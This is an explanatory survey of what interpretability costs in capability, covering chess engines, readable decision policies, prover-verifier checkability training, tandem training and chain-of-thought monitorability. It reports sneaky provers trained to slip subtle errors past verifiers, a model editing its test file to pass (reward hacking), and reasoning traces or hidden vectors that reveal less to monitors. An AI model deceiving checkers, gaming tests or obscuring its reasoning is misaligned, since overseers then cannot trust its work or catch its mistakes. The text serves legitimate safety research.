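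A partner can also help by supplying moves of its own. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, paired Maia with Leela and used a third program, the manager, to choose between their moves when they disagreed. With a Leela network about as strong as Maia, Maia alone scored 0.40 against a weak Stockfish, Leela alone 0.35, and the pair 0.54 with the best manager, which had learned from game results when to choose each player's move. With a strong chess engine as manager, the pair reached only about 0.50, perhaps because the engine judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. With much stronger Leela networks, neither manager improved on Leela alone. An idealised manager that could simulate how each game would continue did improve on it, so the humanlike player's moves could still help, but only in a few positions that were hard to identify.

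### A humanlike move is not an explained move

A humanlike move isn't necessarily easier to explain than one that looks alien. Maia-3 can predict that a player rated 1500 will push a pawn, but its output includes no reason for the push. Monroe and colleagues found parts of the network that respond to familiar ideas such as forks and pins, and could trace them to particular squares. These findings are clues about the network, but they don't justify the move.

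An engine can play a move that hardly anyone would consider but that is easy to check. For example, if it gives up its queen for no visible return, and the opponent has only two legal replies that each allow checkmate on the next move, a beginner can verify the sacrifice in a minute. Tang and colleagues mention research which found that AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond what people knew but can be learned by them.

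Some strong moves may have no short explanation. Hamade and colleagues point out that evaluating positions in games of this general kind is believed to lie outside NP, the class of problems whose right answers have proofs that are quick to check. A move may be best only because thousands of separate variations all work out. In that case, requiring a short reason for every move would rule out some of the best moves, and requiring humanlike moves would not remove the difficulty.

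### Decision rules that people can read

A developer can also require the rule that produces the moves to be readable, without restricting the moves themselves. In 2020, Stockfish, then the reigning computer world champion, came close to meeting this requirement. According to McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, it scored positions with rules that human experts had written, which assigned values to the pieces and their relationships, and combined those scores with a very fast search. Later versions score positions with a small neural network instead, so the strongest form of Stockfish is no longer readable in this sense.

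A programmer could follow every line of the older Stockfish's scoring rules, but the reason for a particular move lay in the huge number of positions the search had visited. In the extreme case, a program could play perfect chess by trying every move, every reply and so on to the end of the game. Its code would fit on a page, but no computer could finish running it. Keeping a program short and readable can thus require more computing power instead of weakening its play, and its individual decisions may still be too long to follow.

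In simpler control tasks, a person can often trace both the rule and the decision. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 19 degrees is a decision tree with one question. If the best action depends only on a few thresholds like this, a small tree loses no reward.

A decision tree loses reward when the right action depends on a combination of measurements. Suppose a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared must stop before a barrier. From a speed of v metres per second, it needs v²/10 metres. A tree can only compare one measurement at a time with a fixed number, so it has to divide the speeds into bands. With bands up to 10, 20 and 30 metres per second, it must brake early enough for the highest speed in each band, which means 10, 40 or 90 metres from the barrier. At 21 metres per second the car needs 44 metres, but the tree brakes at 90, which is 46 metres too early. Thirty narrow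 bands would reduce the error at that speed to about 4 metres, but the tree would then have 60 end points.

The one-line program "brake if v × v is at least 10 times the distance" solves the same problem exactly. The tree lost reward because of its form, not because people had to be able to read it. A developer should therefore try both trees and programs before concluding that a task needs a black box.

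Camera images first have to be turned into measurements such as speed and distance. If a neural network does this, part of the decision is unreadable again. The result also depends on the quality of those measurements, as it does for image classifiers that base their predictions on named concepts.

Developers often get a readable policy by training a neural network and then fitting a decision tree to its choices. Small disagreements between the two matter more over many steps than in a single prediction. If the tree has an independent 99% chance of matching the network at each step, the chance that it matches on all of 200 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. One different action can also lead to a situation the network never encountered, where the tree has no examples to copy. Developers usually address this by letting the tree play, recording the situations it reaches, looking up what the network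 would do in them, and fitting the tree again.

A small decision tree can't copy all of the network's behaviour, so it should be most accurate where a wrong action does the most harm. In the braking task, stopping five metres late causes a crash, while stopping early by the same distance only wastes a little time. A developer can weight each training case by the difference in expected reward between the best and worst actions. Two trees that agree with the network equally often can still earn very different rewards, so the developer should run each tree on the task and measure its reward.

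## Language-model solutions trained to be easy to check

People can read a language model's solutions because they are written in ordinary words, but may still be unable to tell whether the solutions are right. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known experiment on this problem. They trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much weaker model could check. They then measured how much accuracy the model lost and whether people also found its solutions easier to check.

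### What happens when only the answer counts

The unconstrained baseline was a model from the GPT-4 family, lightly trained on mathematical writing and then trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, its solutions became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

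To measure the effect on readers, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. Right and wrong solutions were equally common, so accepting every solution would give an accuracy of about 50%. People were slower and less accurate with the baseline's solutions than with those of the model it started from. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where readers most need to notice mistakes.

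### Why the verifier needs an opponent

Checkability combines completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions, and soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) object that completeness should not require the prover to always be right, since a model can give checkable proofs for most problems and wrong answers to the rest. Their version of completeness requires only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever its answer is right.

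Soundness is much harder to achieve than good average accuracy. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes a verifier that does well on typical solutions from one that, for most problems, accepts no faulty solution at all. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one in every 100 faulty solutions. That sounds reliable, but a prover that can try 100 unrelated faulty solutions has a

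1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of finding one that the verifier accepts. Reinforcement learning makes far more attempts than that, so any verifier that takes part in training needs practice against an opponent that looks for its mistakes.

Kirchner and colleagues therefore had one large model play two roles, assigned by the prompt. The *helpful prover* tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, while the *sneaky prover* tries to get wrong ones accepted. The verifier is a much smaller model that reads a problem and a solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct.

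One round of this *checkability training* has four steps.

1. The researchers collect solutions from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
2. They train a new verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, so that it learns to give the right one a higher score than the wrong one.
3. They train a new prover with reinforcement learning. It gets a role at random, writes a batch of solutions to a problem and receives a reward for each.
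4. They stop once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones, and add the new solutions to the collection.

Each round restarts from the original models and carries over only the collected solutions. The next verifier's training data therefore includes solutions that fooled the previous one.

### The reward rule

The prover's reward depends on the verifier's score and on whether the solution fits the role. A right solution fits the helpful role and a wrong one fits the sneaky role. For each batch, the rule first subtracts the average score from every score, which gives a relative score V′. Then

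- if V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1, whatever the answer;
- if V′ is positive and the solution fits the role, the reward is V′;
- if V′ is positive and the solution does not fit the role, the reward is −V′.

In an invented example, the verifier gives four solutions an average score of 1.

| Solution | Answer | Score | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
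| B | wrong | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | right | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| D | wrong | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The helpful prover loses less for B, which is wrong but fairly convincing, than for C, which is right but unconvincing. The rule thus puts convincing the verifier ahead of being correct, which may explain some of the prover's lost accuracy.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried the opposite priority, giving a fixed penalty to every solution that didn't fit its prover's role, and training went worse. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise style instead of errors. A very small classifier could tell the two provers' solutions apart throughout that training, which supports this explanation. Under the rule in the table, the same kind of classifier did little better than guessing by the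 last round.

### What the theorem assumes and proves

Kirchner and colleagues' Theorem 1 explains why this game is a sensible way to look for checkable solutions. It concerns an idealised version in which the verifier scores each solution between 0 and 1, and does best by giving every right solution a 1 and every wrong one a 0. A prover's reward is always higher for a solution that fits its role than for one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the reward rises with the verifier's score. The verifier moves first, taking into account the provers' best responses. The players are at a *Stackelberg equilibrium* when none of them can gain by changing strategy.

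The theorem assumes that a prover can be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, and that every problem has at least one right and one wrong solution. Under these assumptions, completeness and soundness hold exactly when the game is at such an equilibrium.

One direction of the proof is short. If both properties hold, the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and all score 1, so it can't do better. Every wrong solution scores 0, so the sneaky prover gains nothing by switching to another wrong solution. The verifier makes no mistakes, so it can't improve either.

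The other direction starts from an equilibrium. The verifier must judge the provers' solutions perfectly there, because a perfect judge was among its options. If the helpful prover's solution to some problem were wrong, it could increase its reward by switching to a correct one. If the verifier scored some wrong solution above 0, the sneaky prover could increase its reward by switching to that solution. Neither can happen at an equilibrium, so the solutions are complete and the verifier is sound.

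The theorem describes where the game should end but doesn't guarantee that training will get there. Language models produce random outputs and can't represent every possible rule, and a small verifier can't be a perfect judge. The reward rule that worked in practice also breaks one of the theorem's conditions, because a prover meant to be helpful can earn more for B than for C in the table.

### The measured tax

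Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, people judged its solutions about as accurately as they judged the starting model's. The prover was still less accurate than the baseline. Kim and Lee read the results as about 60% accuracy for the prover and 80% for the baseline, a legibility tax of 20 points. On those figures, the prover gets about twice as many problems wrong. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half of the improvement from training for correctness, which would put the starting model at about 40%.

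The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers from scratch to attack them, and these generally needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. The tests covered only three kinds of attack, so a different one might still work.

The mistakes also became subtler. In one problem, two roommates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. A sneaky solution from a late round divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three. Every later step is correct, and each person's share comes to $100 instead of $75. A reader with 45 seconds and no calculator might easily miss the division error.

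In a pilot study, people got worse at judging sneaky solutions as the rounds went on, but the ten participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their answers. The main study showed people solutions only from the helpful prover, the baseline and the starting model. It therefore provides good evidence that people can judge a cooperative model's solutions, but little evidence about whether they would catch a model trying to deceive them.

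### How weak the verifier can be

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with verifiers of different sizes, measured by the computing power used to pretrain them. Training worked in much the same way when pretraining the verifier had taken between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to pretrain the prover.

With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. One prover, asked for the age of a girl's father, wrote over and over that it would "introduce some useful notations" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. A verifier this weak may be unable to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones at all, in which case the prover learns to produce whatever raises its score.

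When the prover and verifier had equal computing power, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. A strong verifier may also not need a clear solution, because it can fill in missing steps itself.

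A developer who wants solutions that people can check should therefore not simply pick the best available verifier. But the range of verifier sizes that worked is only a rough guide. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mix of old and new solutions for a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power, then used the same mix for other sizes. The largest and smallest verifiers might have worked with better settings. Nobody knows where a person would fall on this scale, either.

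### Why 20 points may be too high or too low

The prover found its answer by writing out its working, and the verifier judged that same text as a proof. A mathematician who had to write every first attempt as a finished proof would probably solve fewer problems. Kirchner and colleagues say their estimate may be too pessimistic for this reason, and suggest leaving the working alone and having a second model turn it into a proof. Kim and Lee built such a translator and lost almost no accuracy.

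The choice of baseline may also exaggerate the tax. Ordinary training gradually makes a model more accurate and its solutions harder to judge, so stopping earlier would have given a less accurate but more legible baseline. Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled rule for when to stop, and they tested people on solutions from only two stages of the baseline's training. The 20-point figure compares the ends of two training runs, but a fair measure would compare the most accurate models at the same level of legibility.

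Some of the loss may come from using one network as both the helpful and the sneaky prover. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the same network was learning to give wrong answers in its sneaky role.

Other features of the experiment could make the tax look too small. It used one set of easy problems whose solutions follow a fairly standard pattern, so a clear solution was usually available. On harder problems, the clear solution might be much longer than the obscure one, or much harder to find. The method also needs problems with known answers, because both the verifier and the prover learn from them. Many of the questions where people most want checkable solutions have no known answers.

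Kim and Lee's rerun suggests that checkability training does lead to lower accuracy than training for correctness alone, but that the size of the gap depends heavily on the setup. Their prover was Llama-2, a small model from 2023, which solved 9.6% of the problems before training. Training for correctness alone raised this to 57.0%, while checkability training raised it to only 22.3%, about a quarter of the improvement. They changed several details, including the training algorithm, and gave the sneaky prover the right answer to speed up training. Their verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, so the two may have been too close in size. They also think a main cause of the gap could have been that the prover wrote no working before the proof. They did not test either model's solutions on people.

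### Better models do not write more checkable solutions by default

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) found no sign that ordinary progress makes solutions easier to check. If it did, developers could avoid the tax by waiting. They measured how well judges, most of them language models, could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading a model's solution. Their score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge who accepts everything gets 50%, however accurate the model is. It also gives equal weight to answers that are easy and hard to judge without the solution.

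Zhu and colleagues followed two small models through the stages of training that turn a raw language model into an assistant. Accuracy rose by as much as 56 percentage points on the kind of school mathematics problems that Kirchner and colleagues used, but the checkability score barely changed. For one model, it got worse during preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers readers prefer. Of the wrong answers that had looked right on their own, judges who then read the solution caught 71.7% before this stage and 60.2% after it. Zhu and colleagues think that preference training makes all solutions more fluent, which removes clues that something is wrong. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest checkability scores.

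Rewriting solutions in a simpler or more orderly style did not reliably help, and on the school problems it made errors harder to catch for every model tested. In mathematics, it helped to compare a solution with several others from the same model and rewrite it to point out where they disagreed. This raised the score by 2.4 to 8.3 points. The final answer stayed the same, so the drawback was the computing power needed to write the extra solutions.

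Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 students on 40 competition problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the solution. The study is too small to show that seeing solutions makes people judge less accurately. Kirchner and colleagues had no answer-only condition, so they learned which solutions are easier to judge, but not how much seeing a solution helps.

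### Training a model so that a weaker one can take over

The reported losses are much smaller for newer methods, partly because these methods are designed to improve something other than checkability. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently and that a solution can be coherent from line to line and still skip steps that only a strong reader can fill in.

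*Tandem training*, which borrows its random turn-taking from tag-team chess, tests for such gaps directly by making a weaker model continue the solution. In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a coin toss before each word decides whether the strong model or the weaker one writes it. Only the strong model learns, and the two succeed only if their joint answer is correct. If the strong model uses a shortcut that its partner can't follow, the partner will probably derail the solution.

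West and colleagues tried this with versions of Llama-2 on school mathematics. The stronger version had learned to repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, and the weaker one had not. Within 20 training updates, the share of solutions with this notation fell from 99% to zero. The stronger model's accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, still above the weaker model's 24%.

Much of that 6-point drop may have nothing to do with the partner. When West and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning without a partner, accuracy also fell with more training, from 40% to 34%, and the notation stayed. Their simple algorithm discards failed solutions, so it probably drifted towards easy problems. An improved version that also learns from failures, and gives less weight to the partner's words, avoided most of the loss and still removed the notation.

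*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to competition mathematics with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and a modern algorithm. The weaker partner was a copy of the model from before this training. A problem counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. In the shared condition, the two models took turns writing one step each. The last column measures how improbable each word or piece of a word is under the weaker model, so lower is better.

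| Training | Solved alone | Solved when sharing | Surprise to the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 55.56% | 52.40% | 0.129 |
| Correctness only, stopped early | 53.14% | 50.60% | 0.114 |
| Correctness, with a strong penalty for departing from the weaker model | 50.15% | 49.15% | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.85% | 54.74% | 0.118 |

With tandem training, the model scored 0.7 points lower when it worked alone and 2.3 points higher when it shared the work. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so a loss of a few points is still possible. Training took 9.4 hours instead of 7.8 because two models have to run at every step.

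The rows for early stopping and the penalty show how much performance simpler methods would lose. Early stopping made the text slightly more predictable than tandem training did, but lost 2.4 points. This supports the suspicion that an earlier baseline would have changed Kirchner and colleagues' tax. The penalty made the text equally predictable but lost 5.4 points, because it discourages every departure from the weaker model, including those that make the stronger model better.

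A weaker model that can continue a solution, or predict its next word, may not have checked it. It might correct an error without flagging it, solve the rest of the problem independently, or continue from a mistake it would have made itself. Tandem training also has no sneaky prover, so the weaker model gets no practice in resisting deception. Neither group tested the solutions on people.

### Rewards for sound steps and for humanlike solutions

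Checking can also raise accuracy when it gives the model better feedback. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) trains a model together with a second one that looks for errors in each part of a solution. The model solving the problem is rewarded for sound steps as well as for the right answer. On a set of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this improved on strong reinforcement-learning baselines by 7.3 points for one model and 10.0 for another. Rewarding each step can identify where a solution went wrong, which a reward for the final answer alone can't do. The gain shows that requiring sound steps need not reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that a much weaker reader could follow them.

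Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, reward solutions that are both correct and similar to human ones. A second model, the *discriminator*, learns to tell human solutions from the trained model's, and the reward is

(1 if the solution passes the test, otherwise 0) × (estimated probability that a human wrote it).

A wrong solution earns nothing however human it looks, so this rule puts correctness first, unlike Kirchner and colleagues'.

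The method raised accuracy at repairing faulty programs from 50% to 65%, about the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. The ordinarily trained model rewrote programs from scratch, despite instructions not to, while Damani and colleagues' model made small changes, much like those of human programmers. Small changes give a reviewer far less new code to read, although nobody measured whether reviewers caught more bugs. On story writing, ordinary training did slightly better than the method in comparisons with human stories, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones.

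The requirement was a net benefit when the test was faulty. In an arithmetic task, the model could pass by altering the file that tested its answer. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it did this more than 96% of the time. With the discriminator, it cheated about 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, almost as high as with a test it couldn't alter. The examples to imitate came from another AI model in this case, and a tenth of them also cheated. A developer who compared only the scores on the faulty test would have judged the cheating model better and mistaken the difference for a capability cost.

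## Keeping a model's written reasoning readable

Before answering a hard question, a language model usually writes a *reasoning trace*, the text in which it works towards the answer. A trace can run to thousands of words and include false starts and corrections, unlike the finished solutions that Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write for a checker. People read traces mainly to find out what a model is about to do. A trace is *monitorable* if a person or a program can use it to predict the model's behaviour, especially misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with contributors from several AI companies, warned that monitorability may be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

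### Why traces drift away from readable text

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows what happens when developers reward nothing but results. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and this rule:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward.

The accuracy reward depends on whether the final answer is right, or whether a program passes its tests. The format reward depends on whether the model puts its reasoning between two required markers. Neither depends on how the reasoning is worded, so a trace in clear English gets the same reward as a jumble of languages and abbreviations if both end in the right answer. If jumbled traces are right slightly more often, training favours them.

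Traces start out readable because the model first learned from text that people wrote. DeepSeek also penalised R1-Zero for departing from a reference copy of itself, but it gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the text could move a little further each time. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek had deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesised that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

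### The price of keeping to one language

For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a third reward:

language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the trace).

A trace with 900 English words out of 1,000 gets a language reward of 0.9. DeepSeek added this to the other rewards, so a model can still get a higher total reward by mixing languages. If a right answer adds 1, switching a tenth of the words out of English lowers the total by 0.1, but the expected total still rises if the switch increases the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points.

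DeepSeek tested the language reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model's accuracy stayed about the same in mathematics and fell slightly in coding. The company accepted the loss because people prefer the more readable traces. The test measured only the effect of keeping to one language. Readability requires more than that, since nonsense in English would earn the full language reward.

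R1's own scores can't provide a better estimate, because DeepSeek changed too many things at once. It began by training the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-friendly style, and accuracy on the AIME fell from R1-Zero's 77.9% to 59.0%. DeepSeek blamed the drop on the small number of examples. After further rounds of training, the finished R1 reached 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero, but it scored lower than R1-Zero on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). The later rounds also added material on writing, coding and general helpfulness, which may have affected these scores too.

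How much capability a model loses by keeping its reasoning readable also depends on who has to read it. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a small model trained to work in the language of the question. When the researchers removed its language reward, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English. Only users who read English could follow the more accurate model.

### Scores for readability

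*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) introduced two scores for reasoning traces, each from 0 to 4. *Legibility* measures whether the person who asked the question could follow the trace. A 4 means everything is easy to understand and in the language of the question, and a 2 means some parts make no sense or the trace mixes languages. *Coverage* measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning this person would need to reach the same output. A trace in a secret code could score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if decoding it revealed every step.

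Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, scored the traces for legibility and coverage. Emmons and colleagues checked the scoring by damaging good traces. Encoding the text or swapping in nonsensical words lowered the legibility score to between 0 and 50% of the maximum, and deleting steps lowered the coverage score. The researchers then scored five models on difficult tests, including the AIME and graduate-level science questions.

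| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

No trace scored below 2 for legibility. Traces usually lost marks for repetition and convoluted structure, though R1 still occasionally switched to Chinese. GPT-OSS sometimes gave a solution that its trace did not derive.

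These results come from a favourable selection of traces. Emmons and colleagues scored only traces that led to right answers, because a model may write confused text when a question is too hard for it, for reasons unrelated to readability. They also left out easy questions, which a model may be able to answer without its written reasoning. The scores therefore exclude failed attempts, which readers may most want to understand.

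All five models are now old. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. A trace can reveal less in this way even if every sentence remains easy to read.

### Training on clear and confusing traces

Developers often train a small model on reasoning traces from a larger one. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained models this way to test whether the traces people find clearest also produce the most accurate models.

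The questions were about overlapping periods in a person's life. One passage lists a man's jobs, and the question is who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. Bhambri and colleagues prepared four kinds of trace: R1's own traces, summaries of them, explanations of them written afterwards, and short traces produced by a fixed rule. A rule-based trace names the relation between the two periods ("during") and quotes the relevant fact. A hundred people, 25 for each kind of trace, rated five examples on scales from 1 to 5.

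| Kind of trace | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| R1's own | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Rule-based | 4.84 | 2.31 |

Before collecting these ratings, Bhambri and colleagues had trained four small models on each kind of trace, using 3,798 questions, and tested them on 950 others. For every model except Qwen3-8B, training on R1's own traces gave the highest accuracy, and training on the rule-based traces that people found easiest gave the lowest.

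The experiment doesn't isolate clarity, because R1's traces are also much longer. They often run to hundreds of words and consider each job in turn, while the rule-based traces average about 45 tokens. A long trace gives the small model more worked examples of comparing dates and more tokens in which to compare them itself. A fair test would compare clear and confusing traces of the same length that contain the same steps.

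Another part of the study held length and form roughly constant. Bhambri and colleagues trained models on rule-based traces that contained the wrong relation and the wrong fact but were always followed by the right answer.

| Model | Answers only, no traces | Correct rule-based traces | Incorrect rule-based traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
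| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |

Requiring a short, clear trace lowered the scores of the two smallest models by 5 and 7 points compared with no trace, and the largest model's score by less than a point. The small models did better with false traces than with true ones, so they can't have been relying much on the content. The pattern also depends on the questions, since correct traces raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 3.4% to 26.3% on real search-engine queries.

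The people in this study rated R1 lower than Emmons and colleagues' automatic grader did. Their 3.46 for following R1's steps is about 60% of the way up the scale, while the grader gave R1 over 99% for legibility. The questions differed, and the grader was instructed not to mark traces down for length or detours, which probably tire human readers most. Neither study tested whether people could find a mistake in a trace.

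### The cost in computing power

Reasoning in text takes computing power for every token. A model uses roughly two arithmetic operations per adjustable number to write one token, so a trace needs about

2 × (adjustable numbers) × (tokens)

operations. Suppose a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers answers correctly after 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and a model with 20 billion needs 8,000 tokens to do equally well (both figures are invented). The large model uses 200 trillion operations and the small one 320 trillion. A developer who chooses the small model because it puts more of its reasoning on the page pays 60% more computing power for the same accuracy.

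Commercial pressure, however, favours shorter traces. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of shortening them in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on graduate-level science questions, with eight attempts at each, and penalised the longer attempts whenever all eight were right. Another language model rated each trace's legibility and coverage on Emmons and colleagues' scales, and the trace's score was √(legibility × coverage). After 200 training steps, the average trace was about a third of its original length, and the average score had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

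Shortening also lowered the model's accuracy by 6 points on the science questions and 19 on the AIME. In one AIME problem, the shortened model used a general formula that gave ten solutions for one case. The correct number was nine, because the problem excluded the ends of the interval. A model that Anwar and colleagues had retrained to write more informative traces listed the solutions and found nine. On another question, with ten statements about neural networks, the shortened model just said that many were false and picked the right one. The retrained model checked the statements in turn and picked the same one, so the extra text there helped only the reader.

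### Training for traces that reveal more

The retraining rewards a trace for making the model's output predictable. For each question x, the model writes several traces z₁, …, zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for trace i is

(1/length of oᵢ) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log (average over k of p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where oᵢ is the output that followed trace i and p is the probability the model gives it. Say the output is a single token with probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, and the reward is log(0.8/0.35) ≈ 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four traces, the trace would have told the reader nothing beyond the question, and the reward would be zero.

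Anwar and colleagues added a cap on the reward for traces that were already informative, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones. They also added a penalty for changes in how the model gets from a given trace to an output, which discourages the model from giving old words new, private meanings. This penalty matters for readability because the reward measures whether the model can predict the output from the trace, which a person might not be able to do.

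The table shows results with the looser of two settings for the penalty.

| Version of GPT-OSS-120B | Science questions | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | AIME | Sentences per trace, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% | 71 |
| Original, retrained | 49.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% | 115 |
| Shortened | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% | 24 |
| Shortened, retrained | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% | 35 |

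For the original model, retraining had no clear effect on accuracy. The 3-point gain on the AIME was measured on only 60 problems and could easily be chance. Retraining did lengthen the traces on the science questions, by 62%, or by 14% with the stricter setting. For the shortened model, retraining restored 56% of the lost monitorability score on the science questions and gave up about a fifth of the token savings. On the AIME, it restored only 24% of the lost score and gave up more than a quarter of the savings.

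When Anwar and colleagues removed the penalty, the retrained model's accuracy on the science questions fell from 46.6% to 27.4%, and its traces grew from 515 tokens to 1,931. Rewarding informative traces without such a penalty can therefore greatly reduce accuracy.

Traces can become more informative without getting longer. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, retraining made a different model's traces about 11% shorter. A monitor that read part of a trace and predicted whether the response would be safe improved from 64% to 75%. Guessing would get 50%. The model also gave fewer unsafe responses, so retraining had changed its behaviour as well as its traces.

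The evidence for the readability gains comes from language models' ratings. Three judges from different companies each rated the shortened model's traces on the science questions about 0.19 points higher after retraining, on the four-point scale. That is a small change, and Anwar and colleagues did not test whether people would notice it.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) compared versions of two small models trained on different data. Training on instruction-following made one of the models highly monitorable but much less capable. Across versions, as capability increased, monitorability in mathematics rose for one model and fell for the other, so developers can't count on better performance to make traces more readable.

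### Reasoning in hidden vectors

A model can also work through a problem without writing anything. An ordinary language model computes a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, uses it to choose a token, and starts the next round of computation from that token. A choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits, whereas a vector of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 64,000 bits. Feeding the vector back instead of the token could preserve much more of the model's work, but it would produce no text for a person to read.

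*Latent Thought Flow* (2026) lists several ways for models to reason without writing out their steps. Some models process silent "pause" tokens before they answer, some learn from written steps that training gradually removes, and some pass vectors from one step to the next. Looped models run the same layers several times for each token. Requiring all reasoning to be in text rules these methods out, and the capability cost is whatever advantage they would have had over written reasoning with the same computing power.

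In some early methods, the hidden steps seem to have contributed little. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) cites experiments on two of them, Coconut and CODI, in which removing the hidden steps barely changed accuracy, especially in logical reasoning. The paper's own method loses accuracy when the researchers blank out its hidden steps, so these steps may contribute more in newer designs.

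Looped models have produced more impressive results, but with more computing power. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports that a looped model called Ouro did far better on the 2026 AIME than two ordinary models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Ouro has 2.6 billion parameters but runs its layers four times per token, so each token took 6.75 times as much computing power as the smaller Qwen model's and 2.63 times as much as the larger one's. To use no more computing power in total, Ouro would have to finish in 15% of the smaller model's tokens or 38% of the larger one's. An equal comparison would give Qwen3-4B the same total computing power as Ouro, which it could use for a longer trace or more attempts. Without that comparison, Ouro's lead doesn't show how much accuracy a developer gives up by requiring a model to reason in text.

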